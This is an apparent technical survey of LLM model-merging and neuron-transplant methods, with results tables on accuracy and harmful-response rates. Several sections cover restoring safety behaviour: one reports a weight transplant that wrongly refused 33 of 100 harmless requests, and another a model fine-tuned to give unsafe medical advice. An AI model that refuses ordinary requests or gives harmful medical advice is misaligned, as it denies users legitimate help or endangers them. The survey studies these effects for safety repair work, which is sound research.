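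SafeMERGE repairs whole LoRA layers. It subtracts an unaligned model's weights from an aligned model's to estimate the direction of safety training, then checks how closely each layer's fine-tuning update matches that direction. If the match is poor, it blends the layer with one from a separately trained safe model. For the Llama-3.1 mathematics specialist, this cut harmful responses from 28.3 to 8.8 percent, below the original model's 11.3, and accuracy stayed at about 78 percent. Djuhera and colleagues also tried choosing layers by how far their weights had moved, but a specialist's skill can depend on large weight changes, and accuracy dropped to 42.1 percent while harmful responses fell only to 17.4.

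### Refusing too much

A model can get a low harmfulness score by refusing almost everything. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) tested for this by copying weights from RealSafe-R1-7B, a safety-trained model, into the matching model without that training. On 100 harmful requests that the donor refused and the recipient answered, copying all the MLP weights produced 61 refusals, while copying all the attention weights produced 8.

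The MLP transplant also refused 33 of 100 harmless requests. Zong and colleagues apparently chose these the same way, from requests that the donor wrongly refused, so the rate on everyday requests would be much lower. The transplant therefore transferred about a third of the donor's wrong refusals, along with three fifths of its correct ones.

They then copied MLP weights in blocks of four layers, at each step adding the block that produced the most new refusals. Layers 8 to 11 were added first in all six searches, across two pairs of models and three test sets. Yi and colleagues also found that repairing layers 8 to 11 reduced harmful responses most, though it lowered accuracy on the news task. But on their own, these layers restored only 13 of the 100 refusals, so they are far from the whole mechanism.

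Transplanting more of the donor did not always increase refusals. On one set of 30 harmful requests, the model refused 24 with six blocks transplanted and 19 with all seven. In the larger test, the figures were 64 and 61 out of 100, a difference small enough to be noise. The search's reported results also come from the same requests used to choose the blocks, which favours the partial transplants.

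### Protecting refusals during a merge

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LED-Merging*, chose which weights to merge by estimating each weight's effect on the model's answers. They multiplied the weight by the gradient of the loss, which approximates how much the loss would change if the weight became zero. The method keeps a specialist's change to a weight only if the weight scores highly in both the specialist and the base model. If a weight is important for several tasks, the method discards all the specialists' changes to it and leaves it at its base value. ARM instead leaves a contested neuron at its merged value.

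With Mistral-7B, they merged an instruction-tuned model and a mathematics specialist:

| Model | Harmful responses on HarmBench | School mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned model | 54.8% | 50.2% |
| Mathematics specialist | 46.0% | 75.4% |
| Task arithmetic | 55.8% | 60.9% |
| LED-Merging | 16.0% | 50.3% |
| LED-Merging, contested weights kept | 63.0% | 72.9% |

Discarding the contested changes made the model much safer but removed almost all of the mathematics gain. The resulting model was also far safer than either original model, so the method did more than protect existing refusals. Some of the apparent safety could come from the model following instructions less well, because a model that answers badly also gives less usable harmful advice.

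A merge of three Llama-3-8B models showed a similar loss of capability. The model made with LED-Merging gave harmful responses to 20.8 percent of requests, compared with 32.0 percent for task arithmetic and 41.3 percent for TIES. Its mathematics accuracy was 52.4 percent, although the instruction-tuned model had scored 81.1 percent and the mathematics specialist 79.0 percent. Model Stock, which selects no neurons, had similar results, with 23.3 percent harmful responses and 52.9 percent accuracy. The gap was wider on a second safety test, where LED-Merging gave 10.4 percent harmful responses and Model Stock gave 17.8 percent.

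### Pasting the output of 17 attention heads

An experiment from August 2026 restored sound medical advice without editing any weights. The researcher, who calls the work exploratory, ran a version of Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned to give bad medical advice alongside the clean original. While the bad model answered, the researcher replaced the outputs of 17 of its attention heads, the parallel units that bring in information from earlier tokens, with those from the clean model.

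The search covered 784 heads and 224 groups of MLP neurons. It first shortlisted the 200 units that fine-tuning had changed most. It then pasted in each one separately and measured how far the model's scores on multiple-choice medical questions moved towards the safe answer. Finally, it added the best units one at a time, keeping a unit only if it helped and did not lower a separate science score too far. The 17 units it kept were all heads in layers 12 to 19.

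An AI judge then rated written answers to 36 new questions, without knowing which version had produced them:

| Version | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| Bad model | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| Bad model with 17 heads pasted | 27 | 8 | 1 |
| Bad model with three safe examples in the prompt | 23 | 4 | 9 |
| Bad model with an instruction to be careful | 10 | 3 | 23 |

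Pasting the heads worked much better than leaving the bad model alone. It gave 27 safe answers against 23 with the three examples, a difference that could easily be chance, but the difference in unsafe answers, 1 against 9, probably isn't. The examples are far easier to use, though, because they require neither a second model nor access to activations. After the researcher adjusted the search for a version of Llama-3.1-8B with the same kind of bad training, pasting 14 units raised that model's safe answers from 3 to 19 out of 30, compared with 24 for the clean model.

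As a control, the researcher pasted in 17 random units, which moved the multiple-choice score by 1.5 logits (the raw scores behind a model's probabilities), compared with 8.0 for the chosen heads. However, the chosen heads also moved the unrelated science score by 4.3 logits, compared with 0.2 for the random units, so part of the heads' effect was not specific to medicine. The random units were tested only on multiple-choice questions, and those scores predicted the written answers poorly. The instruction to be careful scored higher than the three examples on multiple choice but produced fewer than half as many safe written answers.

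Copying the weights of these 17 heads might do nothing. The researcher describes the bad training as a change to the MLPs' down matrices. If it changed nothing else, the two models have identical attention weights, and transplanting them would leave the bad model unchanged. A head's output, however, depends on all the layers before it, so pasting it also carries over the effects of the clean model's earlier MLPs. This may be why pasting head outputs worked so well here, when transplanting attention weights restored so few refusals for Zong and colleagues.

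The experiment also doesn't show whether the paste would preserve a useful skill, because the bad model had learned nothing worth keeping. An engineer who has the clean model and needs no other skills could just use it.

### Choosing by effect or by activity

Two of these studies compared ways of choosing weights within the same method. Wanda multiplies a weight's size by the typical size of its input, so it depends partly on activity. SNIP multiplies the weight by its gradient to estimate the weight's effect on the answer, as LED-Merging does.

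| How the weights were chosen | Harmful responses after NLSR repair | Mathematics accuracy after LED-Merging |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 46.1% | 25.6% |
| Wanda | 31.4% | 39.6% |
| SNIP | 30.1% | 50.3% |
| NLSR's own rule | 20.4% | |

The harmful-response rate in the NLSR test was 56.6 percent without repair. Repairing randomly chosen weights therefore achieved 29 percent of the reduction achieved by repairing the weights that NLSR's own rule selected. Yi and colleagues attribute this to safety weights that the random choice happened to include, but moving any part of the model towards a safer donor might also help.

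Wanda and SNIP did about equally well in the NLSR test, but SNIP was clearly better in LED-Merging. There, models merged using random or Wanda selection followed instructions so poorly that Ma, Liu and colleagues reported no safety score for them. Selecting by estimated effect, as SNIP does, has a modest advantage in these two studies, though neither tested ARM's rule of ranking whole neurons by their average activity.

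The two approaches can also be combined. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026), a study of models that handle images and text, first finds neurons whose activations are associated with refusal. It then replaces each candidate's activation with an average value and keeps the neuron only if this changes the probability of refusal significantly more than the same test does for 300 control neurons. ARM could add a similar check before copying, but with roughly ten thousand neurons in each transplant, an engineer would probably have to test them in groups.

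## Is copying neurons better than using activations to guide the merge?

No experiment clearly shows which approach is better. ARM scored higher than AIM and NeuronMerge in the agent tests described earlier, but Feng and colleagues did not tune either of those methods. Another experiment compared copying neurons with blending the same neurons or resetting them to the base model, and all three scored almost the same. Papers on methods that use activations to guide the merge usually report gains of a few points at most, and some of those gains disappear in other groups' tests.

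### Keeping the base model's busiest channels in place

*Activation-Informed Merging of Large Language Models* (Heyrani Nobari, ArjomandBigdeli et al., 2025) describes AIM, a method for choosing which weights should stay close to the base model. It is based on the fact that changing a weight affects the output more when the weight's input is large. For example, a weight change of 0.01 shifts the output by 0.1 if the input is 10, but by only 0.005 if the input is 0.5.

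AIM runs the base model on general text and records the average absolute size of each input channel. It divides these averages by the largest one in the layer, which gives each channel a value $A$ between 0 and 1. If $\Delta$ is the change that an ordinary merge would make to the base weights, AIM uses

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \big[1 - A(1-\omega)\big]\,\Delta.$$

With the recommended $\omega$ of 0.4, weights on the most active channel keep 40 percent of their change from the base model, and weights on a channel half as active keep 70 percent. The down matrix's input channels are the MLP neurons, so AIM keeps the output weights of the most active neurons near the base model, whereas ARM replaces many such neurons with a specialist's.

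Heyrani Nobari and colleagues added AIM to five ways of merging three Llama-2-13B specialists, one each for code, mathematics and following instructions. These are the means over six benchmarks:

| Merge method | Without AIM | With AIM |
|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 29.5 | 33.2 |
| DARE with task arithmetic | 29.0 | 33.7 |
| DARE with TIES | 30.3 | 34.3 |
| TIES | 27.8 | 26.6 |
| WIDEN | 37.0 | 37.6 |

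WIDEN without AIM scored higher than every other method with AIM. The largest percentage gains came in merges that had scored very low without AIM. In one merge of two specialists, the score on HumanEval, a coding test, rose by 122 percent, from 5.5 to 12.2, which was still below the base model's 17.1.

AIM can only reduce the changes a merge makes. Scaling down all the changes equally would also bring the merged model closer to the base model, and it might give a similar gain without using activations. Heyrani Nobari and colleagues did not test this.

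### Grouping neurons by what activates them

In *NeuronMerge*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2025) sorted the base model's neurons into groups before merging. They ran the model on 1,200 texts, divided equally between general writing, mathematics, code and translation. For each neuron, they found the ten texts that produced its highest absolute activations at any token. If six of the ten were code, the neuron went into the code group. Taking the maximum should pick up neurons that fire strongly at a single token, which ARM's average can miss.

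The method merges only the general neurons and resets the others to the base model. If $w_j$ stands for the weights of neuron $j$ and $\tau_{t,j}$ for the change made to them by specialist $t$,

$$w_j^{\text{merged}} = \begin{cases} w_j^{\text{base}} + \sum_t \alpha_t\, \tau_{t,j} & \text{if } j \text{ is a general neuron,} \\ w_j^{\text{base}} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A separate calculation sets the coefficients $\alpha_t$ for each layer, and another merge method handles attention.

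On Qwen2.5-7B, the three specialists averaged 76.6 on their own tasks. Task arithmetic scored 75.4, DARE 76.1 and the better version of NeuronMerge 76.8. On Llama-3.1-8B, the specialists averaged 60.5, task arithmetic 59.0 and NeuronMerge 59.9. NeuronMerge recovered most or all of the loss, but ordinary merging had lowered scores by only about 1.5 points. Fine-tuning had barely changed these specialists, whose neurons had a cosine similarity of up to 0.999 with the base model's. The agent specialists lost far more when merged, and in that setting NeuronMerge's Qwen3 model scored little better than the base model.

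Gu and colleagues also tried copying. They merged the mathematics and coding specialists in three ways, changing only how they treated the mathematics and code neurons:

| Treatment of both groups | Mean of mathematics and coding |
|---|---|
| Copied from the matching specialist | 70.42 |
| Blended | 69.89 |
| Reset to the base model | 70.80 |

Resetting beat copying by little more than 0.30, the amount that one of the coding test's 164 problems changes this mean. The choice of neurons seems to have mattered more. When Gu and colleagues reset the same number of randomly chosen neurons, the mean fell to 68.4, and the merged model solved about 40 fewer mathematics problems and three fewer coding problems. But NeuronMerge beat plain task arithmetic by only two coding problems and was level with it in mathematics.

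Resetting works only if the base model already has most of the skill. Qwen2.5-7B could do school mathematics before fine-tuning, so its own mathematics neurons may have been good enough. Qwen3-8B had almost no office skill before fine-tuning, so resetting its office neurons could not be expected to provide that skill. The case for copying is stronger for Qwen3-8B, although nobody has run this comparison on agents.

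### Choosing a coefficient for each layer

Activation-Guided Consensus Merging, or ACM, gives each layer its own merge coefficient. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation-Guided Consensus Merging for Large Language Models*, run the base model and the specialist on about 100 reasoning questions. In each layer, they estimate the mutual information $I$ between the two models' activations, which measures how much one set of activations reveals about the other. The layer's coefficient is

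$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{1+e^{-tI}},$$

with $t$ usually 0.7. A layer whose activations have changed a lot has low mutual information and keeps more of the specialist's change. Yao and colleagues first subtract the largest value of $I$, so the most similar layers have values near 0 and a coefficient near 0.5. A layer 1.5 below the maximum gets 0.74.

The main test combined Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which gives short answers, with a DeepSeek reasoning model trained from it. The aim was to keep the reasoning model's accuracy while shortening its answers.

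| Model | Mean accuracy on six mathematics tests | Change in answer length |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model | 54.5 | |
| Task arithmetic | 53.5 | −48.7% |
| TIES | 54.8 | −53.0% |
| AIM | 55.0 | −55.3% |
| ACM with TIES | 55.8 | −55.3% |
| Preference training (DPO) | 56.7 | −15.0% |

Ordinary TIES already achieved nearly all of the reduction in length. ACM's lead over AIM comes from AIME, a 30-problem competition where ACM solved ten problems and AIM solved eight. On the other five tests, ACM averaged 60.3 and AIM 60.7.

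ACM had a larger lead at 1.5B, scoring 43.3 against 39.1 for TIES and 21.8 for AIM. But three of AIM's six scores in that table are identical to the base model's, which suggests a copying error. In a merge of mathematics and code specialists based on Llama-2-7B, ACM added only 0.1 points to either task arithmetic or TIES. The mathematics specialist scored 46.5 on school problems and the merges about 23, so better layer coefficients did almost nothing to restore the lost skill.

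ORCA also sets coefficients by layer, but bases them on outliers, which are activations more than five times the layer's mean. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Outlier Matters* that accuracy fell much faster when they reduced the reasoning model's share in layers with many outliers. ORCA gives those layers coefficients up to 0.1 above the target. It also scales down some of the reasoning model's weights before merging, and adjusts three layers during use according to the input. Zhu and colleagues report answers 54 to 58 percent shorter on Qwen2.5-7B and accuracy 2.4 to 5.7 percent higher than with existing methods. The adjustment during use needs the separate models' weights for those three layers, so that version of ORCA is more complicated to run than a fixed merge.

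### Protecting reasoning while adding knowledge

RCP-Merging comes closest to protecting a named skill. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RCP-Merging*, keep all of a reasoning model's changes and add only some of a domain specialist's:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \tau_{\text{reasoning}} + \lambda\, M \odot \tau_{\text{domain}}.$$

The mask $M$ is 1 for each weight change the method accepts and 0 for the rest. Like the selection in LED-Merging, it depends on gradients and so measures estimated effect instead of activity. As Yang and colleagues describe the rule, the score for weight $i$ on a domain example is

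$$C_i = g_i\,\theta_{d,i} + \frac{\lambda_r}{2} F_i\,(\theta_{d,i} - \theta_{r,i})^2.$$

Here $\theta_{d,i}$ and $\theta_{r,i}$ are the weight's values in the domain and reasoning models, and $g_i$ is its gradient on the domain example. The first term is negative if the weight helps with that example. $F_i$ is the average squared gradient on reasoning examples, so the second term is a large penalty if the domain model has moved a weight that reasoning depends on. The method accepts a change if the score is negative on most domain examples, meaning the benefit outweighs the penalty.

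The printed formulas do not match this description. The preprint makes the first term positive and the penalty negative, so the rule would accept changes when their estimated harm to reasoning is large. The conference version, *RCP-Merging* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), makes both terms positive, so the rule would accept nothing. The code presumably follows the description more closely, but anyone implementing the method from the paper would need to check.

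The main test merged a medical specialist with the 7B DeepSeek reasoning model:

| Test | Reasoning model | Medical specialist | Task arithmetic | RCP-Merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA | 38.0 | 51.0 | 31.0 | 55.5 |
| MedQA | 30.2 | 53.5 | 39.3 | 54.1 |
| School mathematics | 86.7 | 81.5 | 63.5 | 84.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 56.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 33.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.8 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 18.4 |
| Mean of all eight tests | 51.2 | 40.9 | 25.0 | 49.4 |

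The merged model kept all of the medical skill and most of the easier mathematics, but it solved only 10 AIME problems, compared with the reasoning model's 17. In a similar test on Llama-3.1-8B, removing the reasoning penalty cut the mean score from 68.3 to 41.4, below the base model's 54.8. The merge therefore depends heavily on the penalty, even though the penalty doesn't completely protect the hardest reasoning.

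The choice of base model probably made the ordinary merges look worse. The DeepSeek model comes from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which Yao and colleagues used as its base. Yang and colleagues instead measured its changes from the general Qwen2.5-7B, so its task vector also included the extra mathematics training that separates the two Qwen models. Changes that large tend to merge badly. RCP-Merging avoids much of this problem because it starts with the complete reasoning model.

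Yang and colleagues also added AIM to two other merging methods in each of three settings. Adding AIM lowered the mean in five of the six comparisons, including from 23.1 to 15.6 in the medical test. AIM's gains on Llama-2 therefore don't carry over reliably to other models.

### Correcting the weights after the merge

*FeatCal* (2026) adjusts a finished merge to bring its internal activations closer to the specialists'. It divides the difference at each layer into a part that comes from the layer's own merged weights and a part that comes from altered inputs passed on by earlier layers. The method therefore works from the first layer to the last, measuring the inputs again after each correction.

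Let $X_t$ be the inputs that a weight matrix receives in the partly corrected model on examples of task $t$, and let $W_t$ be the specialist's version of the matrix. Apart from a factor that balances the tasks, FeatCal chooses

$$W^\star = \arg\min_W \sum_t \big\|W X_t - W_t \tilde X_t\big\|^2 + \lambda \big\|W - W_{\text{anchor}}\big\|^2.$$

The target input $\tilde X_t$ is a mixture of the specialist's input and $X_t$. The anchor, a combination of the merged and base weights, limits how far the correction can go. Solving a set of linear equations gives the best $W$ without gradient descent.

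FeatCal can do better than averaging when tasks use different input channels. Suppose one specialist has weights (3, 0) on two channels and another has (0, 5). Averaging them gives (1.5, 2.5), which halves each specialist's nonzero weight. If the first task uses only channel 1 and the second only channel 2, FeatCal can move the weights close to (3, 5) and restore both outputs. If both tasks use the channels in the same way, it has to trade accuracy on one output against accuracy on the other.

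FeatCal worked very well on image classifiers. With CLIP-ViT-B/32 and eight tasks, it raised the accuracy of a task arithmetic merge from 67.5 to 85.5 percent and that of a stronger merge from 84.5 to 88.8 percent. A single model trained on all the tasks scored 88.6 percent, and separate models specialized for each task averaged 90.3 percent. Eight examples per task were enough to reach 82.9 percent, and the usual 256 took 53 seconds to process.

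The results for language models were weaker:

| | Base | Specialists | Task arithmetic | With FeatCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 61.1 | 64.1 | 60.1 | 62.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.5 | 70.4 | 63.5 | 65.8 |

The repaired 8B model was still worse than the untouched base model. Its instruction-following score rose by about 15 points to 60.8, compared with the base model's 72.8. The repaired model's school mathematics score and one of its two coding scores fell slightly.

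Some of the 8B model's gain may have come from moving the merged weights back towards the base weights. For both language models, the anchor was halfway between the merged and base weights, but the pull towards it was 300,000 times stronger for the 8B model. At that strength, the pull outweighs the calibration data for most combinations of inputs. A plain merge at half strength would show how much the data contributed, but the published comparison does not include one.

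In the image experiments, calibration brought the model's activations closer to each specialist's, but its weight changes pointed less in the specialist's direction than before, on all eight tasks. Restoring a specialist's behaviour therefore doesn't always require moving towards its weights. Once earlier layers have changed, different weights may produce the required output better than the specialist's own. ARM copies a neuron unchanged even though its inputs now come from other layers, while FeatCal adjusts for those inputs.

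### How much plain merging achieves

Any of these methods should have to beat a simple merge. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* tested six methods that use no activations, on four Llama and Qwen models with 12 public fine-tuned versions of each. The researchers merged up to 15 random selections of each size and tested the results on 16 benchmarks. The table shows the mean change from the base model in points:

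| Method | Two models merged | Four | Twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | −0.02 | +0.50 | +1.02 |
| Model Stock | +0.02 | +0.06 | +0.13 |
| TIES | +0.11 | +0.14 | +0.13 |
| Task arithmetic with subspace boosting | −4.52 | −2.55 | +1.07 |
| TSV-Merge | −1.41 | −1.75 | −2.36 |
| Iso-C | −0.47 | −1.23 | −5.36 |

Only task arithmetic gave a reliable, noticeable improvement. Every merge of six or more models beat its base, and for three of the four bases, most merges of four or more also beat the best fine-tuned version. That is a modest achievement, because only a quarter of the fine-tuned versions had beaten their base. The last three methods in the table change the main directions of the combined update, and two of them got worse as more models were added. None of the benchmarks involved tool calls.

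A method that uses only weights can also beat one that uses activations. In *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026) merged Qwen2.5-7B specialists in mathematics and code. LEWIS, which uses activations, averaged 56.1 on six general tests. Task arithmetic averaged 49.5, TIES 61.1, and their own method, PRISM, 67.8.

PRISM averages the specialists' changes, then shrinks each averaged change by a threshold and sets those smaller than the threshold to zero. The threshold for layer $l$ is $\sigma_l\sqrt{2\log n_l}$, where $\sigma_l$ measures how much the specialists disagree in that layer and $n_l$ is its number of weights. With 100 million weights, a change must be larger than about six times $\sigma_l$ to avoid being set to zero, so PRISM discards nearly all of them. This prevents a collapse by keeping the merged model close to the base,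 but loses much of what the specialists learned. The merged model scored 30.2 on a harder mathematics test, compared with 53.6 for the mathematics specialist.

The same disagreement measure can identify a bad merge before anyone builds it. Across 22 merges, a score based on it flagged five of the seven that performed far worse than their base model and none of the 15 harmless ones. Lee and colleagues then predicted 14 new outcomes and got 12 right. Calculating the statistics for a 7B model takes about two minutes on an ordinary processor.

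### Choosing between the options

| Option | Data needed | Main computing cost | What it protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | Development tasks to set the scale | Benchmark runs | No particular skill |
| AIM | General text | Running the base model | The base model's general abilities |
| NeuronMerge | Texts sorted by skill | Running the base model | The base model's task neurons |
| ACM | About 100 questions | Running the base and specialists | No particular skill |
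| RCP-Merging | Reasoning and domain examples | Gradients for both models | Reasoning |
| FeatCal | Up to 256 examples per task | Running all models and solving equations | Every calibrated task, in part |
| ARM | Transcripts with marked role spans | 12 to 14 GPU-hours of tracing | Neurons active on other tasks |
| Joint fine-tuning | All the training data | A full training run | Every task in the data |
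| Separate specialists | Examples for testing the routing | Memory for each model | Each specialist's full skill |

A team that keeps the original files can undo any of the merges, but removing one skill is harder. With task arithmetic, the team can subtract the task vector of the specialist that supplied the skill. With ARM, it can restore the overwritten neurons, unless a later transplant has changed some of them again. FeatCal fits all the tasks together, so the team has to repeat the calibration without the task it wants to remove.

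Joint fine-tuning is simpler if the team has all the training data and can afford the run. It also lets the model learn tasks that combine several skills, which none of the merging methods trains directly. FeatCal matched joint training on images, but no experiment here compares the two on agents.

Separate specialists are simpler when requests are easy to sort and losing a skill would be a serious problem. Three 8B models need about 48 GB of memory at the usual 16 bits per weight, while one needs 16 GB. If the team used LoRA, the specialists can share one base model and need much less extra memory. Keeping them separate avoids interference completely, but it works poorly for a job that needs two specialists at the same step.

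Merging makes most sense when the training data is unavailable and memory is limited. A team could then start by comparing the base model, each specialist and several weighted averages on its own tool-calling tasks. If one skill is still weak, copying neurons and FeatCal are both reasonable to try. No published test appears to compare those two directly, or to compare ARM with ACM, ORCA or RCP-Merging. A fair comparison would use the same specialists, backbone and calibration transcripts for each method, and count invalid outputs as well as completed tasks.

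## Are the most active neurons the ones that produce the behaviour?

Some of the most active neurons probably do produce the behaviour, but no experiment has shown this for ARM. Ranking neurons by activity identifies those that are most active while a model writes a tool call. For a transplant to help, those neurons must also affect the call, and the donor's versions must differ from the backbone's in a way that improves it.

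The method therefore depends on two inferences, either of which can fail. The first is that neurons active during tool calls are needed for tool calls, and the second is that those neurons are enough to carry tool calling to another model.

### From active to needed

A neuron may be active during tool calls only because it is active on all text, although ARM's protection step should keep most such neurons out of the transplant. An active neuron may also have little effect on the output. If its down column is tiny, the neuron contributes little even at an activation of 20. Two very active neurons with opposite columns cancel each other out. A neuron that raises the score of every possible next token by the same amount has no effect, because the model's probabilities depend only on the differences between scores.

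Still, strong activity and effect are related. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. This is a good reason to record activations, but it suggests a different ranking from ARM's, because the percentiles compare a neuron's activation with its own usual range, while ARM compares neurons' average activations with each other.

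Switching a component off directly tests whether a model needs it. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* reports that disabling just five of more than a thousand attention heads can make a model's mathematical performance collapse, while its general knowledge and fluent writing survive. A skill can therefore depend on very few components, although this evidence concerns attention heads, which ARM never copies.

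Switching off one neuron at a time can miss important ones, since other neurons may have the same function. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Tests on groups of neurons are therefore more informative, especially for a method that copies around ten thousand at once.

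### From needed to transferable

Even a neuron that the donor needs may be useless to copy, because the backbone may already have almost the same neuron. In this example, both models give the two neurons the same input, and each neuron raises the score of a closing brace:

| | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Activation in the donor | 20.0 | 1.5 |
| Activation in the backbone | 19.9 | 0.3 |
| Effect on the score per unit of activation | 0.5 | 0.5 |
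| Contribution in the donor | 10.00 | 0.75 |
| Contribution in the backbone | 9.95 | 0.15 |
| Change from copying the neuron | 0.05 | 0.60 |

Switching off neuron A in the donor would lower the score by 10, so the donor depends on it, but copying it would add only 0.05. Copying neuron B, which looks unimportant by comparison, would add 12 times as much.

This may be common among sibling models. The ARM candidates shared about 92 to 96 percent of their salient neurons with the specialists, and fine-tuning usually changes individual weights very little. In the NeuronMerge experiment, the specialists' neurons were nearly identical to the base model's, and copying, blending and resetting the same neurons gave almost equal scores.

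High activity does make a small weight change matter more. If the donor's effect per unit were 0.502 instead of 0.500, copying neuron A would add another 0.04, but the same change in neuron B would add only 0.003. What counts is activity combined with change. For a given running state $x$ in the backbone, copying neuron $j$ changes its output by

$$\delta_j = a_j^{\text{donor}}(x)\, d_j^{\text{donor}} - a_j^{\text{backbone}}(x)\, d_j^{\text{backbone}},$$

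where both versions of the neuron read the same state. An engineer can calculate this before copying anything. A neuron for which $\delta_j$ is close to zero on every relevant token isn't worth transplanting, however active it is.

### Large activation differences without large weight changes

ACT, the channel-copying method described earlier, ranks channels by how much their outputs differ between two models. A channel like neuron A ranks low because its output is nearly the same in both. But a large difference in output doesn't mean the channel's own weights have changed.

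Jin and colleagues checked how often the channels with the largest activation differences also had the largest weight changes in their Qwen2.5 pair, a mathematics specialist and a general-purpose model. They took the top 1 percent of channels on each measure, defining weight change as the length of the difference between the two models' rows.

| Skill | Channels in both sets | Share |
|---|---|---|
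| English mathematics | 816 | 4.7% |
| English science | 936 | 5.3% |
| Arabic mathematics | 983 | 5.6% |
| Arabic science | 670 | 3.8% |
| Expected by chance | about 175 | 1.0% |

The channels that ACT selects overlap with those that changed most four to six times as much as chance would give, but about 95 percent of the selected channels are not among the most changed. Jin and colleagues count this in favour of their method because they think activations reveal weights that matter for a skill but were poorly trained in fine-tuning, and that weight changes alone would not be enough to find them.

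The other reading is that many of these channels are passing on changes made in earlier layers. Let $w_D$ and $w_R$ be a channel's weights in the donor and the recipient, and $x_D$ and $x_R$ its inputs. The difference in output then has two parts:

$$w_D \cdot x_D - w_R \cdot x_R = (w_D - w_R)\cdot x_D + w_R \cdot (x_D - x_R).$$

Copying the channel can transfer only the part of the output difference that comes from $w_D - w_R$. Suppose the weights are (1, 2) in both models, the donor's input is (3, 1) and the recipient's is (1, 1). The outputs are 5 and 3, a large difference, but copying the weights has no effect because the difference arose earlier in the network.

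Each reading could be true of some channels, but the overlap figures aren't enough to tell which. A modest weight change can also produce a large output difference when the input is large. In this pair, the differences were typically about 1 but reached about 1,000. The measure of weight change is also biased, because longer rows tend to have longer differences. In Qwen2.5-7B, rows of the down matrix have about 5.3 times as many weights as rows of the gate and up matrices, so the same average change per weight makes their difference about 2.3 times as long.

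Jin and colleagues also found that the top channels for a skill stayed much the same when they replaced the mathematics specialist with a coding specialist. They conclude that the channels belong to the skill. But both pairs included the general-purpose model, and channels that vary a lot on a certain kind of text could rank highly whichever specialist is in the pair.

A simple check would be to feed the recipient's inputs through the donor's weights, one channel at a time. If the output hardly changes, the difference came from earlier layers.

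### Finding a location and choosing where to edit

Researchers met a similar problem when editing facts stored in language models. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether finding where a model stores a fact helps researchers decide where to edit it, using 652 facts known to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model.

Causal tracing is a method for locating a fact in a model. In one example, adding noise to the subject of a sentence, "Space Needle", cut the probability of the answer "Seattle" from 92 percent to 0.1 percent. Restoring the original MLP outputs in a few neighbouring layers at a time then showed how much of the probability each group of layers brought back. In a separate test, the editing method ROME wrote a false answer into one layer, and this was repeated for nine different layers.

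Edits did not work best in the layers with the strongest tracing effects, so tracing did not show where to edit. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing result raised this to only 94.8 percent. At layer 6, ROME's default, stronger tracing effects went with slightly worse edits.

ROME succeeded more than 96 percent of the time in every layer except the last, so there wasn't much variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues found the same lack of connection between tracing results and editing success with other editing methods, models and datasets. Even on an editing task they designed to resemble tracing closely, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than following the tracing results.

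Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, asked whether a successful edit shows that the behaviour is located where the edit was made. They tested Alpaca-7B on questions that people often answer wrongly. They used a standard method to pick the 16 attention heads, out of 1,024, whose outputs best distinguished true from false answers. Adding a fixed "truthful" direction to those heads made the model's answers more truthful, and worked far better than the same kind of edit at 16 random heads.

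Wang and Veitch weakened this apparently strong evidence for the location when they trained the best possible edit for each set of heads. The random heads then often did as well as the selected ones, and both did about as well as training the output weights of all the heads. They also tried 24 heads individually. Five of these worked about as well as full training, and none of the five had stood out in the original search.

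A neuron transplant is more like the fixed edit than the trained one, because fine-tuning has already set the donor's weights. Selected neurons could therefore beat random ones by a wide margin. This would show that the selection rule is useful for transplants, which is what an engineer needs to know, but not that the skill exists only in those neurons, since other neurons with suitable weights might produce it too.

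The results for facts may not apply fully to skills. *Capability Localization* reports that individual facts could not be localised reliably, but that it was possible to localise parameters linked to what many examples of a task have in common. Tool calling is closer to the second case because a model repeats the procedure across thousands of requests, while a fact such as the location of the Space Needle comes up rarely.

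### How models represent a tool call

The most detailed evidence on tool choice comes from whole hidden states, the running states that pass between layers. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, recorded the state just before a model wrote a tool's name. They averaged it over two or three example requests for each tool, giving one "tool vector" per tool. To push a model from tool $a$ to tool $b$, they added the difference between the two vectors to the state:

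$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha(\bar h_b - \bar h_a),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push.

They tested this on 210 ordered pairs of tools with eight models of 4 to 27 billion parameters. The push made the model write the target tool's full name in 56 to 78 percent of pairs, depending on the model, and in 77 percent for Qwen3-8B, which ARM's specialists come from. Random vectors of the same length switched the tool in at most three of the 210 pairs.

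At the last layer, the push works much like raising the score of the first word of the target's name, so it can't switch a call from "get_weather" to "get_news", which both begin with "get". The push does more than this in the middle layers. Wu and colleagues removed the part of the push that directly raised the scores of tool names and rescaled the rest to the push's original length. In the three models they examined closely, 92 to 100 percent of the switches remained at the layers where the method had its clearest advantage, but almost none remained at the last layer. The models seem to represent a preference for a tool before they turn it into a word.

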